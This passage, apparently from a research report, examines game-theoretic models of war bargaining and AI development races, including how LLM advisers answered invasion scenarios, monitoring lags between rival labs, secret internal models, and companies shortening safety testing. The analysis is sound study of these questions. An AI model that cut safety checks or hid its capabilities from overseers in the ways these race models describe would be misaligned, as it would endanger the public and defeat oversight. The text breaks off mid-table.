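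Other models gave very different answers. In a scenario resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the average score for willingness to invade was 2 for GPT-4o and 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. When the opportunity to invade was closing, Claude's score rose by 19 points, while GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly. Claude's score was also lower when victory was more likely, which Chupilkin thought might mean that the model had difficulty with the scenario. Two governments with the same intelligence could receive opposite advice because they used different models.

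These results are too old to show how current models would respond, but a government could repeat the tests on any system it planned to use. It could describe the same crisis with and without a deadline, or with slightly different forecasts. If changing only the wording changed the advice, the government would have good reason not to rely on it.

Such tests can't show how leaders would use the advice. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, in a game with no real consequences, and no official could question or overrule them. A real leader might ignore a reckless recommendation, or use it to justify an attack they already wanted. To find out which is more likely, researchers would need to give AI advisers to experienced officials in a simulated crisis and compare their decisions with those of similar officials without AI. That experiment would still differ from a real crisis because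 the officials would know that nobody could die.

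## Could AI forecasting shorten a war already under way?

Once a war begins, the two sides start to find out which of them was right about their relative strength. An AI forecast could shorten the war by helping them find out sooner, if they believed it.

In *Bargaining and War*, Wagner (2000) points out that nearly all wars end because the states fighting agree to stop, not because one of them can no longer fight. Bargaining therefore continues during the war, and any explanation of the war has to include why the two sides couldn't make their deal earlier. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) answers that they first had to learn enough about each other. Under his principle of convergence, fighting can stop once the two sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is.

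### How battles bring beliefs together

Suppose A is either strong or weak. If it is strong, it has a 60% chance of winning each battle and a 75% chance of winning the war. If it is weak, those chances are 40% and 25%. A thinks there is an 80% chance that it is strong, while B thinks there is a 20% chance. As in Smith and Stam's model, the two sides start with different beliefs, and neither treats the other's confidence as evidence. If they fight to the end, each side loses the equivalent of 6% of the prize's value. To keep the example simple, assume that battles give evidence of A's strength but don't change A's chance of winning the war.

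By Bayes' rule, each battle A loses cuts the odds that it is strong by a third. Each win cancels a loss, so the total change in the odds depends only on the difference between A's losses and wins.

| A's losses minus its wins | A's belief that it is strong | B's belief that A is strong | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
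| 4 | 44% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 26% | 2% | 0.320 | 0.321 |

After A has lost six more battles than it has won, the gap between the two beliefs has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 24, and a deal is only just possible. The gap closes slowly at first because A's defeats shift both beliefs in the same direction. After two net losses, A will accept 0.08 less than before, but B has also cut its best offer by 0.05.

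A weak A still wins 40% of its battles, so the two sides take about 25 battles on average to reach a deal. In about 8% of these wars, a weak A happens to win six more battles than it loses and gets the terms a strong A would get.

### What a forecast would save

Now suppose an AI can always tell correctly at the start whether A is strong or weak. The table shows the average number of battles before a deal is possible. The last column assumes A is equally likely to be strong or weak.

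| Who believes the forecast | If A is weak | If A is strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Only A | 0 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Only B | 35 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both sides believe a forecast, they avoid all the fighting that would otherwise follow. If only one side believes it, the effect depends on whether that side was wrong to begin with. Suppose A is weak. If only A believes the forecast, it will settle for as little as 0.19, while B, which still thinks A might be strong, would concede up to 0.41, leaving room for a settlement. A therefore has reason to keep what it has learned to itself. If only B believes the forecast, B lowers its best offer from 0.41 to 0.31. A then accepts only after seven net losses instead of six, and the war lasts ten battles longer.

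An imperfect AI can still shorten the war. If both sides know that it is right 90% of the time, its forecast counts as much as slightly more than five net losses. When the forecast is right, they need about five more battles on average instead of 25.

### What offers show that battles don't

Armies also learn from what the other side offers and refuses. In Slantchev's model, two sides take turns making offers and fight a battle after each refusal. One side knows its own strength, and the other has to estimate it. Battles give noisy evidence of that strength, but a weak army can't pretend to be strong in them for long. Offers and refusals are more precise evidence, although a side can choose them to mislead.

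A numerical example in Slantchev (2006), a correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, shows the difference between learning from a refused offer and learning from a battle. A state thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is weak, a 36% chance that it is moderately strong and a 4% chance that it is very strong. The state first makes an offer that only a weak rival would accept. If the rival refuses, the state can rule out a weak rival, and the chance that it faces a very strong one rises from 4% to 10%. A battle follows, but no battle can rule out a type of rival, because a strong army sometimes loses. If the state loses the battle, the chance that its rival is very strong rises to 27%, and if it wins, that chance falls to 2%.

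Slantchev's original proof contained a mistake about what one side would infer from an offer, but his main conclusions survived the correction. In the corrected version, strong and moderately strong rivals may both make demands that they know the other side will reject, so a demand often reveals less than a refusal. The two sides can also settle before all private information has been revealed.

In Filson and Werner's 2002 model, each battle consumes resources that the two sides can't fully replace, so it changes their strength as well as revealing it. An attacker may start a war because it underestimates the defender, and the defender then fights to show that it doesn't have to concede so much. An AI adviser for either side would have to estimate how strong each army was at the start and forecast how much strength each would have left after the next battle.

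Robert Powell's 2004 model of learning while fighting allows many offers between battles. According to Fearon and Jin's *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (2021), the result depends on what one side doesn't know about the other. If it doesn't know how much the other suffers from fighting, a rapid series of offers can settle the dispute with almost no fighting. If it doesn't know how well the other can fight, at least one battle may be necessary, and evidence from both the bargaining and the fighting contributes to the deal.

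Fearon and Jin find that hidden strength can keep a war going for years, even if the two sides can exchange offers very quickly. They compare the problem to buying a used car, where the seller's willingness to accept a price suggests that the car may be bad. In war, a side that accepts modest terms reveals that it is weak, and its enemy can then go back to fighting or demand more. Both sides therefore avoid concessions, and may spend a long time repeating demands that they know the other will refuse. Serious negotiations begin suddenly, once fighting has revealed the balance of strength.

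A shared forecast could help most in a war that continues because one side, A, fears that accepting modest terms would reveal its weakness to its rival, B. If both sides already believed that A was weak, accepting those terms would reveal nothing new. A private forecast would not have this effect, because B would still learn from a concession that A was weak.

How much time a forecast could save also depends on when it arrives. In many small insurgencies, the government can't tell whether it could ever crush the rebels, and each year they survive is evidence that it couldn't. Suppose a government starts out 80% sure that the rebels are weak, and each year has a 30% chance of crushing them if they are weak but no chance if they are strong. If the rebels are still fighting after five years, the government should be only 40% sure that they are weak, and after ten years 10% sure. A reliable forecast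 could save much of that time if it came in the first year, but by the tenth it would add little to what the government had already learned.

### Each side can shape what the AI reads

Slantchev treats the results of battles as evidence that neither side can manipulate. But an AI usually learns about a battle from casualty reports, intercepted messages, satellite images and drone footage, and armies can manipulate all of these, for example by hiding losses or publishing only footage of successful strikes. An army can't pretend for long to hold a town it has lost, but it can hide how many soldiers it has left to defend the next one, and that number may matter more to a forecast of the whole war.

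If both sides know that a particular AI influences the talks, they have more reason to deceive it. A side might waste troops on a minor attack just before a negotiating session because a small advance would shift the forecast in its favor. In Slantchev's model, armies already have a reason to seek a last-minute victory, since the terms of a deal depend on the military position when the two sides make it.

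### When news makes a deal less likely

A forecast, like a single battle, can also make a settlement less likely for a while. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) models a state that makes one demand of a rival. The rival knows the state's chance of winning a war, but the state doesn't, and at first it considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, the state demands 0.9 of the prize, and the rival refuses 80% of the time.

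Suppose the state then loses a skirmish. It becomes less uncertain and lowers its demand to 0.7, but the risk of refusal rises to 84%, because the rival is now more likely to be strong and a strong rival would refuse even the lower demand. If the state had won, the risk would have fallen to 67%. Averaged over winning and losing, the skirmish reduces the risk to about 76%, but Fey also finds cases in which even a long series of such signals will almost certainly leave the risk higher than before. The risk is certain to fall to zero only in the very long run, as the uncertainty disappears.

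Fey thinks this may explain why studies of real wars have reached different results. In 2008, Ramsay found little support for the idea that battles end wars by revealing information. In 2014, Kaplow and Gartzke found preliminary evidence that less uncertainty about military strength goes with less conflict. A study of average effects could miss a connection between information and conflict if some battles bring the two sides closer to a deal and others move them further from one.

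### Wars that last after both sides have learned

Most wars between states are fairly short. Powell cites figures showing that the 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. Civil wars last much longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon doubts that hidden information can explain such long wars, because after a few years the fighters on both sides usually understand each other's abilities, tactics and resolve quite well.

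Commitment problems can explain long wars better than hidden strength can. A government may offer rebels a share of power if they disarm, but it can take the share back once they have. Jackson and Morelli expect wars of this kind to last until one side wins or the costs become overwhelming, while wars over hidden strength can end when that strength becomes clear. Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) likewise traces the longest and deadliest wars between states largely to commitment problems.

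Distrust can also make a side fight on after bad news. In May 1940, as France was collapsing, British leaders considered asking about peace terms and decided against it. Dan Reiter, in *How Wars End* (2009), attributes such decisions partly to the fear that the enemy would break any agreement. British leaders already knew that the war was going badly, and a better forecast of the fighting would not have removed that fear.

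An AI could forecast whether the enemy would keep a peace deal, but the forecast might prolong the war. Suppose a deal is worth 0.5 to side A if its enemy B keeps it and 0.2 if B attacks again, while fighting on is worth 0.35. A accepts only if it thinks the chance of another attack is below 50%. If A first puts that chance at 40% and then learns from a reliable forecast that it is 70%, A will avoid a bad deal it would otherwise have signed, but the war will continue. The forecast could still help both sides if it also showed which guarantees would bring the chance below 50%.

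Commitment problems can't be the whole explanation either. Fearon points out in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that if nothing else kept a war going, it would end only when one side won or when an outside event, such as a third country's intervention, made an agreement enforceable. But most wars between states and perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements, and outside intervention doesn't account for all of these.

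Sometimes a side needs to learn how much its enemy wants. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, finds that fighting may fail to bring the two sides' beliefs closer together when one doesn't know how far the other wants to conquer it. In *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003), destructive fighting can occur even between states that have no secrets from each other.

Leaders may also prolong a war to save themselves. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans studied leaders who can expect prison, exile or death after even a modest defeat, and so have little more to lose from a severe one. If an AI forecasts a 10% chance of victory, a leader who cared only about the country might settle, but one who expects to die after any defeat may fight on. Goemans found this pattern in Germany during the First World War, when its leaders held out for large gains even as their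 prospects worsened.

### Would shorter wars mean more wars?

If leaders expect AI to end wars quickly, they may be more willing to start them. In the original example of the disputed province, A gained by attacking if it had less than 0.5. If A expects a short war that costs each side only 0.02 instead of 0.1, it gains by attacking if it has less than 0.58. The bargaining range also shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, so a much smaller disagreement about the odds is enough to prevent a deal.

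If two rivals trusted the same forecast before a war, they would not need to fight even a short one. War becomes a danger if they keep their estimates to themselves in peacetime but expect a trusted forecast to produce a settlement soon after fighting starts. They would then see war as a way to find out who was right without heavy losses.

If forecasting made wars shorter, weak states might be the most tempted to fight. Slantchev shows that a state can gain from a war it expects to lose if its rival overestimates its strength, because the rival may offer generous terms early on to avoid a long fight. The state would risk less on this gamble if wars were shorter. But a forecast that the rival trusted would reveal the state's weakness, and the rival would then have no reason to be generous.

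More wars could still mean less fighting in total. If wars lasted a quarter as long and broke out twice as often, the world would spend half as much time at war. But leaders could be wrong about how short a war would be. Their private forecasts might lead them to expect a quick settlement that the enemy, with a different forecast, would reject.

### The war in Ukraine

By December 2026, Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for more than four and a half years. Russia had expected to win quickly, but this proved wrong within weeks, and in the spring of 2022 it withdrew its forces from around Kyiv. If that mistake had been the only obstacle to peace, the two sides should have been able to settle soon afterwards. They negotiated that spring, but the talks failed, partly over how other countries would guarantee Ukraine's security.

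Russia and Ukraine were negotiating again in late 2026. After talks in Abu Dhabi, Davyd Arakhamia, a member of Ukraine's delegation, said the two sides could reach a resolution before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). A week later, Euronews' *Russia plays for time* (2026) described Moscow as stalling while Europe and the United States pushed for direct talks. Hyatt's *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports* (2026) says the US secretary of state doubted Russia's intentions but said the United States would keep negotiating.

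A negotiator such as Arakhamia may predict a deal partly to encourage one, or so that the other side is blamed if the talks fail. An AI that learned from such predictions would have to allow for these motives.

Some of the remaining disagreement seems to be about what would happen after a deal. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S.-led talks shift to Europe’s post-war relations with Russia, analyst says* (2026) reports that Vadym Denysenko, who heads a Ukrainian analytical centre, thought the talks had moved from Ukraine to Europe's future relations with Russia. European governments had reason to worry about how Russia would use a peace, and a more accurate estimate of the next battle would not settle that. Rubio had doubts about what Russia wanted, and battles are also poor evidence of that.

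AI could still help the two sides agree on one part of their relative strength, namely how long each can keep fighting. That depends partly on oil revenues, foreign elections and votes on military aid. AI forecasters have done well on public events of this kind, and both governments could check the same system's record on them. But if both believed a forecast that aid to Ukraine would fall sharply in a year, Ukraine would have more reason to settle now and Russia would have more reason to wait. Russia would also find it hard to promise credibly that it wouldn't ask for more once the aid had fallen.

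Armies already use AI in the war, for example to find targets in drone and satellite images. This may change who wins a battle, but it helps the talks only if it also changes what both sides expect. Governments rarely reveal the advice behind their negotiating positions, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether an AI forecast had changed either side's position.

In other conflicts, AI has had a more visible role in peace talks, though not as a forecaster. In 2020 the United Nations consulted hundreds of people at once in Yemen and Libya, using software that sorted their written answers and showed which views had wide support. Negotiators can use such software to learn which terms the public might accept. This could widen the range of deals a leader dares to sign, even if the two armies still disagree about who is winning.

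## Does knowing a rival's progress make a technology race safer?

A state or company that fears falling behind can try to outrun its rival instead of fighting it, and one way to go faster is to do less safety work. If the technology is dangerous enough, an accident could harm everyone. Several mathematical models of such races differ on whether racers take fewer risks when they know how far their rivals have got, mostly because the models rest on different assumptions about what the racers can do and see.

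### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works safely with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

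A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 minus its enmity, a number between 0 and 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the team gets only 0.1 from a rival's safe win, little more than it gets from a disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give for two teams. A higher maximum spreads the teams further apart, so skill matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners.

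| Enmity | Maximum capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | none | 13% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, the risk doubles when the teams learn each other's capabilities. In the third row, where the teams are less hostile, learning this makes the race safer. But the race is safest in every row when the teams don't even know their own capabilities.

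The second row shows why. A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time, so half the time cutting corners on safety would endanger a victory it would have had anyway. It therefore chooses a fairly high safety level of 0.8. If each team knows its own capability, a weak team knows that it will rarely win, so it has little to lose by cutting corners. A strong team gives up part of its advantage for safety, which brings its score closer to those of weaker teams. When scores are closer together, a small cut in safety lets any team overtake more possible rivals. Even a team with the maximum capability then chooses a safety level of only 0.76.

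Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance. They knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Better forecasts of AI progress would remove this kind of ignorance even if they included no information about a rival.

### Adding luck

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states, A and B, have net performances k_A and k_B, each equal to the state's capability minus its safety level. A's chance of winning is

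e^(m·k_A) / (e^(m·k_A) + e^(m·k_B)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the original model. The payoffs are also the same as in that model, with enmity now written as η.

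Suppose two states know they are exactly tied, and η is 0.9. If m is below about 2.2, both choose full safety, because cutting corners would hardly improve their chances of winning. They choose a safety level of 0.44 if m is 5, and 0.22 if m is 10.

If the states know they are not tied, the size of the capability gap matters. In a perfectly decisive race, the leader's safety level is that gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest level the leader can choose without tempting the other state, the laggard, to overtake it.

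With η at 0.9 and a gap of 0.09, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1. To overtake it, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.01, which would make winning worth 0.01 to it. Losing is also worth 0.01, because the leader succeeds safely one time in ten and the laggard values that success at 0.1. The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking, but the leader's safety level still leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If the gap is 0.9, the leader can choose full safety. The laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.1 to win, so winning would be worth 0.1 to it, the same as letting the leader win.

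When states learn each other's capabilities, the race becomes safer if those capabilities are far apart and more dangerous if they are close. Which effect is larger on average depends on m. In a numerical example with η at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above about 6.

When m is high and both capabilities are public, the leader gives up most of its lead for more safety, and the two states end up with almost the same performance. A tiny cut in safety could then decide the race. If m falls, luck matters more and the same cut gains much less, so both states quickly become more careful. If each state knows only its own capability, the winner usually finishes further ahead, so a modest fall in m barely changes either state's chances. Weak states keep neglecting safety, and the greater role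 of luck also makes them more likely to win.

At the values in this example, the extra danger from public knowledge shrinks to almost nothing as m grows without limit, because the original model's formulas then put the risk at about 49% with or without public knowledge. The extra danger is much larger when capabilities vary more, as in the first row of the table.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that, at any level of decisiveness, states that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' never face a higher risk than states that each know only their own. They regard this ignorance as a limiting case, because real states usually have some idea of how to build a new technology.

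In their model, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because its rival may win and spoil the result. In a perfectly decisive race where neither state knows any capability, with η at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, both states choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's safety matters equally, they choose 0.44, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. This version is closer to AI, because a company that comes second still trains and deploys powerful systems.

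Forecasting may also change how decisive a race seems. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when they are more certain about what success requires. An AI adviser that showed two governments exactly how much computing power they needed could therefore make both less careful, even if neither learned anything new about the other.

### Sputnik, South Africa and the bomb

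Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several historical races, and use the space race as their example of a dangerous race between close rivals with public information. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given low priority to the speed of the American satellite programme. That month, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower then made the programme a priority again, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik.

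This is good evidence that a public demonstration can speed up a rival, but weaker evidence that the rival will take risks with everyone's safety. An American satellite launch failed in December 1957, but that kind of failure mainly harms the launching country. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

The paper gives South Africa as an example of close rivals whose race stayed safe because information was private. South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. No rival started racing in response. But South Africa was not close to the lead in any race. The superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so they had no reason to cut corners to stay ahead of it. Secrecy probably helped South Africa avoid sanctions or an attack, but that is a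 different benefit from the one in the model, where two nearly equal rivals are safer because neither knows how close the other is.

They also use the American missile build-up that followed Khrushchev's boasts as an example of a state racing because it wrongly believes it is behind. This fits the years before 1961, but by 1961 the United States knew it was well ahead, and it still went from 40 intercontinental missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. In the model, a state that learns it is far ahead should instead become more cautious.

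The atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long the work would take. They spent far more on it and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and his colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, not impossible. The United States had also entered the war by 1942, which may explain the change better than decisiveness does.

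Fear of a German bomb drove much of the American project to build an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A better forecast of German progress might have calmed at least some of the project's supporters.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In the models so far, each side chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other as they race. Each improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as the most advanced technology keeps improving, a disaster could end both companies' profits. That risk is gone once both have stopped.

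If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a company would choose to stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level as its own. A company that reaches this point can safely stop, because its rival will see that it has stopped and will then prefer to stop too.

A monitoring lag, the time between a rival's action and the moment others learn of it, weakens this reasoning. A company that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the risk of disaster continues in the meantime. If the lag is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. If it is short enough, both always stop, but they go further than they would with perfect monitoring because each wants the other to stop first. The excess disappears as the lag approaches zero.

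In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, with time counted in years, stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each company, and racing forever is worth 1.2 years. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the monitoring lag averages more than 15 years. So if each company knows the other is rational, even slow monitoring may be enough to prevent an endless race.

The problem is much harder if each company suspects its rival would never stop. The table shows the same example, but with each company putting the chance that its rival is willing to stop at only 8%. The figures are in years of current profit.

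| Average monitoring lag | Stop together as planned | Break the plan and stop only after seeing the rival stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If two companies plan to stop together but see each other's progress with a lag of 3.3 years, each does best to stop as planned, because it would take too long to find out whether its rival had stopped. With a lag of one year, each does better to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. With a lag of six months, a plan to stop together still fails, but a company gains by stopping first, because a rival willing to stop would soon notice and follow.

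Faster monitoring removes one way for the companies to stop racing when the monitoring lag falls below about 2.3 years, and makes another possible when it falls below about seven months. But even with a six-month lag, two companies that are both willing to stop could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%. With instant monitoring, that probability is at most 30%.

This trap exists only for a narrow range of beliefs. In the example, each company must put the chance that its rival is willing to stop between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the plan to stop together fails. A government or company that wanted a halt might therefore gain more by convincing its rival that it would stop than by giving that rival slightly faster news.

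### Hidden models and pacing

AI companies can slow down without stopping permanently. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, pause, and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady but slower rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more capable of the two companies' AIs is ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing means slowing progress in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

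Suppose a company that races increases its profit by 50% a year through its own progress, while a racing rival reduces that profit by 25% a year. Safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and the companies discount future profits at 30% a year. If the disaster rate while AI is ahead of safety is below 0.125 a year, the companies can't sustain pacing, because each would rather accept the risk and race. If the rate is between 0.125 and 0.25, either pacing or racing can be an equilibrium. Above 0.25, pacing still can be, but racing can't.

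That calculation assumes each company can see the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies keep their newest models internal for a time, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a model is deployed and rivals can see what it can do. The table applies their formula to the same example.

| Disaster rate per year while AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
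|---|---|
| 0.10 | none |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | any delay |

Between the two extremes, pacing works through the threat of a race. Both companies hold back as long as each sees the other doing so, and both race if either is caught racing. A company that secretly raced during a 14-month delay would gain a lead equal to seven months of development at full speed. Its rival could then race too but would never catch up, because both would be moving at the maximum speed. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, which weakens the threat.

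Greater openness makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it. With any delay, both companies racing is also an equilibrium, so they would still have to agree to pace and expect each other to comply. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as staff of the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment.

Their model probably understates the problem with hidden AI. It assumes that an AI system produces neither profit nor danger until its company deploys it. A real company can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, so a secret lead may grow faster than their model allows. An unreleased system could also cause harm before anyone outside the company knows what it can do.

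### When the rival will go ahead anyway

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a higher risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan (2026) reaches a very different result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, two rivals race to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first takes almost the whole prize. If the AGI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same loss.

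Suppose deployment costs 10, each rival loses 100 in a disaster, and the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe. A rival that looked only at its own expected gain would deploy if the prize were worth more than 120. But it expects to lose 50 from a possible disaster whichever side deploys, so it prefers to be first whenever the prize is worth more than 20. If the prize is worth between 20 and 120, both race to deploy even though the winner expects a net loss. If each rival would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the upper limit rises to 1,020 and the lower limit stays at 20.

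The size of the disaster cancels out only on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would also wait, holding back would reduce the risk of disaster, so the size of the disaster would matter again. A reliable forecast that the rival would wait could therefore slow this race more than a more alarming estimate of the danger would.

Beliefs about a rival's safety work matter too. If one side thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, it expects to save 10 by deploying first. In the example, that covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. If each side underrates the other's safety work, as Tan thinks rivals may, accurate information about it would make both hurry less. But if the rival is careless, accurate information would make the more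 careful side hurry more.

Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a leader that can see its rival is years from deployment can take time over safety. Near the end, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. This is a plausible extension of the argument, but Tan does not work it out mathematically, and it assumes that the laggard has a system it could deploy.

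In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) offer a simpler model in which two countries each choose whether to accelerate. Both are likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first is greater than the risks they see in rushing. If the risks are greater, mutual restraint becomes more stable, but they may still race. Since both countries have the same information from the start, the model doesn't show what would happen if one learned more about the other's progress. Abraham and colleagues do think effective coordination would require common knowledge of the shared risks.

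### Why the answers differ

The table compares what the racers choose and what they may learn in each model.

| Model | What each side chooses | What it may learn | Effect of learning more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A safety level, once | Capabilities | More danger if enmity is high and capabilities vary widely |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A safety level, once | Capabilities | Learning a rival's capability reduces danger unless the race is very decisive |
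| *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Whether the rival has stopped | Usually less danger, but sometimes more when trust is low |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Its speed, at every moment | The rival's progress, after a delay | Pacing becomes easier if the risk is in the middle range |
| Tan | When to deploy | How close the rival is | Calm early, a rush near the end |
| Abraham and colleagues | Whether to accelerate | Nothing new about the rival | Not examined |

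When each side chooses only once, it can use information about its rival's progress to judge how strong the rival is, but not to reward restraint or punish racing. If it learns that the rival is close behind, its only available response is to cut corners on safety. When the sides choose repeatedly, each can hold back for as long as it sees the other doing the same, so information about the rival's behaviour supports cooperation.

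Whether a side can reverse its choice also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops first can't start again, so it takes a large risk if its rival keeps going. Fudenberg and Koh note that if companies could resume, the threat of doing so might persuade both to stop earlier. Being able to resume could also let a race go on longer than it otherwise would.

Most AI development seems better described as a series of repeated, reversible choices. Companies train one model after another, can change speed between them, and learn about their rivals' progress only after a delay. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models all these features, but with only two companies and with safety knowledge that advances at the same rate whatever they do.

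If one side took a final step to a decisive advantage, the other could no longer punish it by racing. The threat that supports pacing would disappear, and the models with a single choice would become more realistic. If both sides could forecast when that step was coming, the threat might weaken even earlier, because each would know how little time was left to carry it out.

AI forecasts may also supply the less useful kind of information, an estimate of the rival's capability, which is what a government learns in the single-choice models. To sustain pacing, the government also needs to know whether the rival is speeding up now, and the rival needs to know that the government can detect a speed-up.

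None of these papers tests its model on data. The authors chose the historical cases as illustrations, and the numerical examples use assumed values. Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race, so we can't tell whether it is above or below the crossing point near 6 in Emery-Xu and colleagues' example. Researchers could at least run laboratory races in which volunteers see different amounts of information about each other, as others have done in experiments on bargaining and war.

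## How does watching competitors shape when AI companies release models?

In most models of technology races, each side either knows its rival's progress or doesn't. AI companies know part of it. They can study every model a competitor sells, but they have to guess what newer models it has built and when it will release them. A company that expects a rival's launch may release its own model earlier than planned, and may shorten safety testing to do so.

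### What a company can see

A company can test a rival's model the day it goes on sale, and public tests soon show how it compares. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 57, according to 字母榜's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026).

Staff who change employers take knowledge with them. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get trade secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation. Leaks can also reveal a company's plans. In 2026, leaked material described a new tier of Anthropic models. Building permits, satellite images and chip sales give a rough idea of how much computing power a rival has.

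People also bet on release dates in prediction markets such as Polymarket. If an employee who knows the date places a bet, the price moves and competitors may notice. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in such markets.

Companies sometimes announce their own release plans. The head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, said publicly that Gemini 4 was close, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. But a company's forecast of its own release can be wrong. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, recalls that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that its next major model would come in June. The model most people expected, Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out, and Google did not unveil Gemini 4 until 30 September. A competitor that had cut its testing short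 to beat the June launch would have done so unnecessarily.

Unreleased models are much harder to observe than released ones. A rival may not know that a model exists, how capable it is, or whether it has failed its developer's safety tests.

### When a rival's date speeds up a release

Economists call this kind of contest a preemption game. Each side chooses when to act, and going first brings an advantage. An AI company that waits can improve and test its model for longer, but a rival may win attention and customers first.

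Suppose a company has a finished model, and each of the first ten weeks of testing adds 2 to the value of its launch. Its rival is equally likely to launch in any of the next ten weeks and won't change its date whatever the company does. If the rival launches first, the company loses a fixed amount but no longer has a reason to hurry, so it completes its testing. The table shows how long the company tests on average.

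| Loss from launching second | Testing if the rival's date is unknown | Testing if the date is known |
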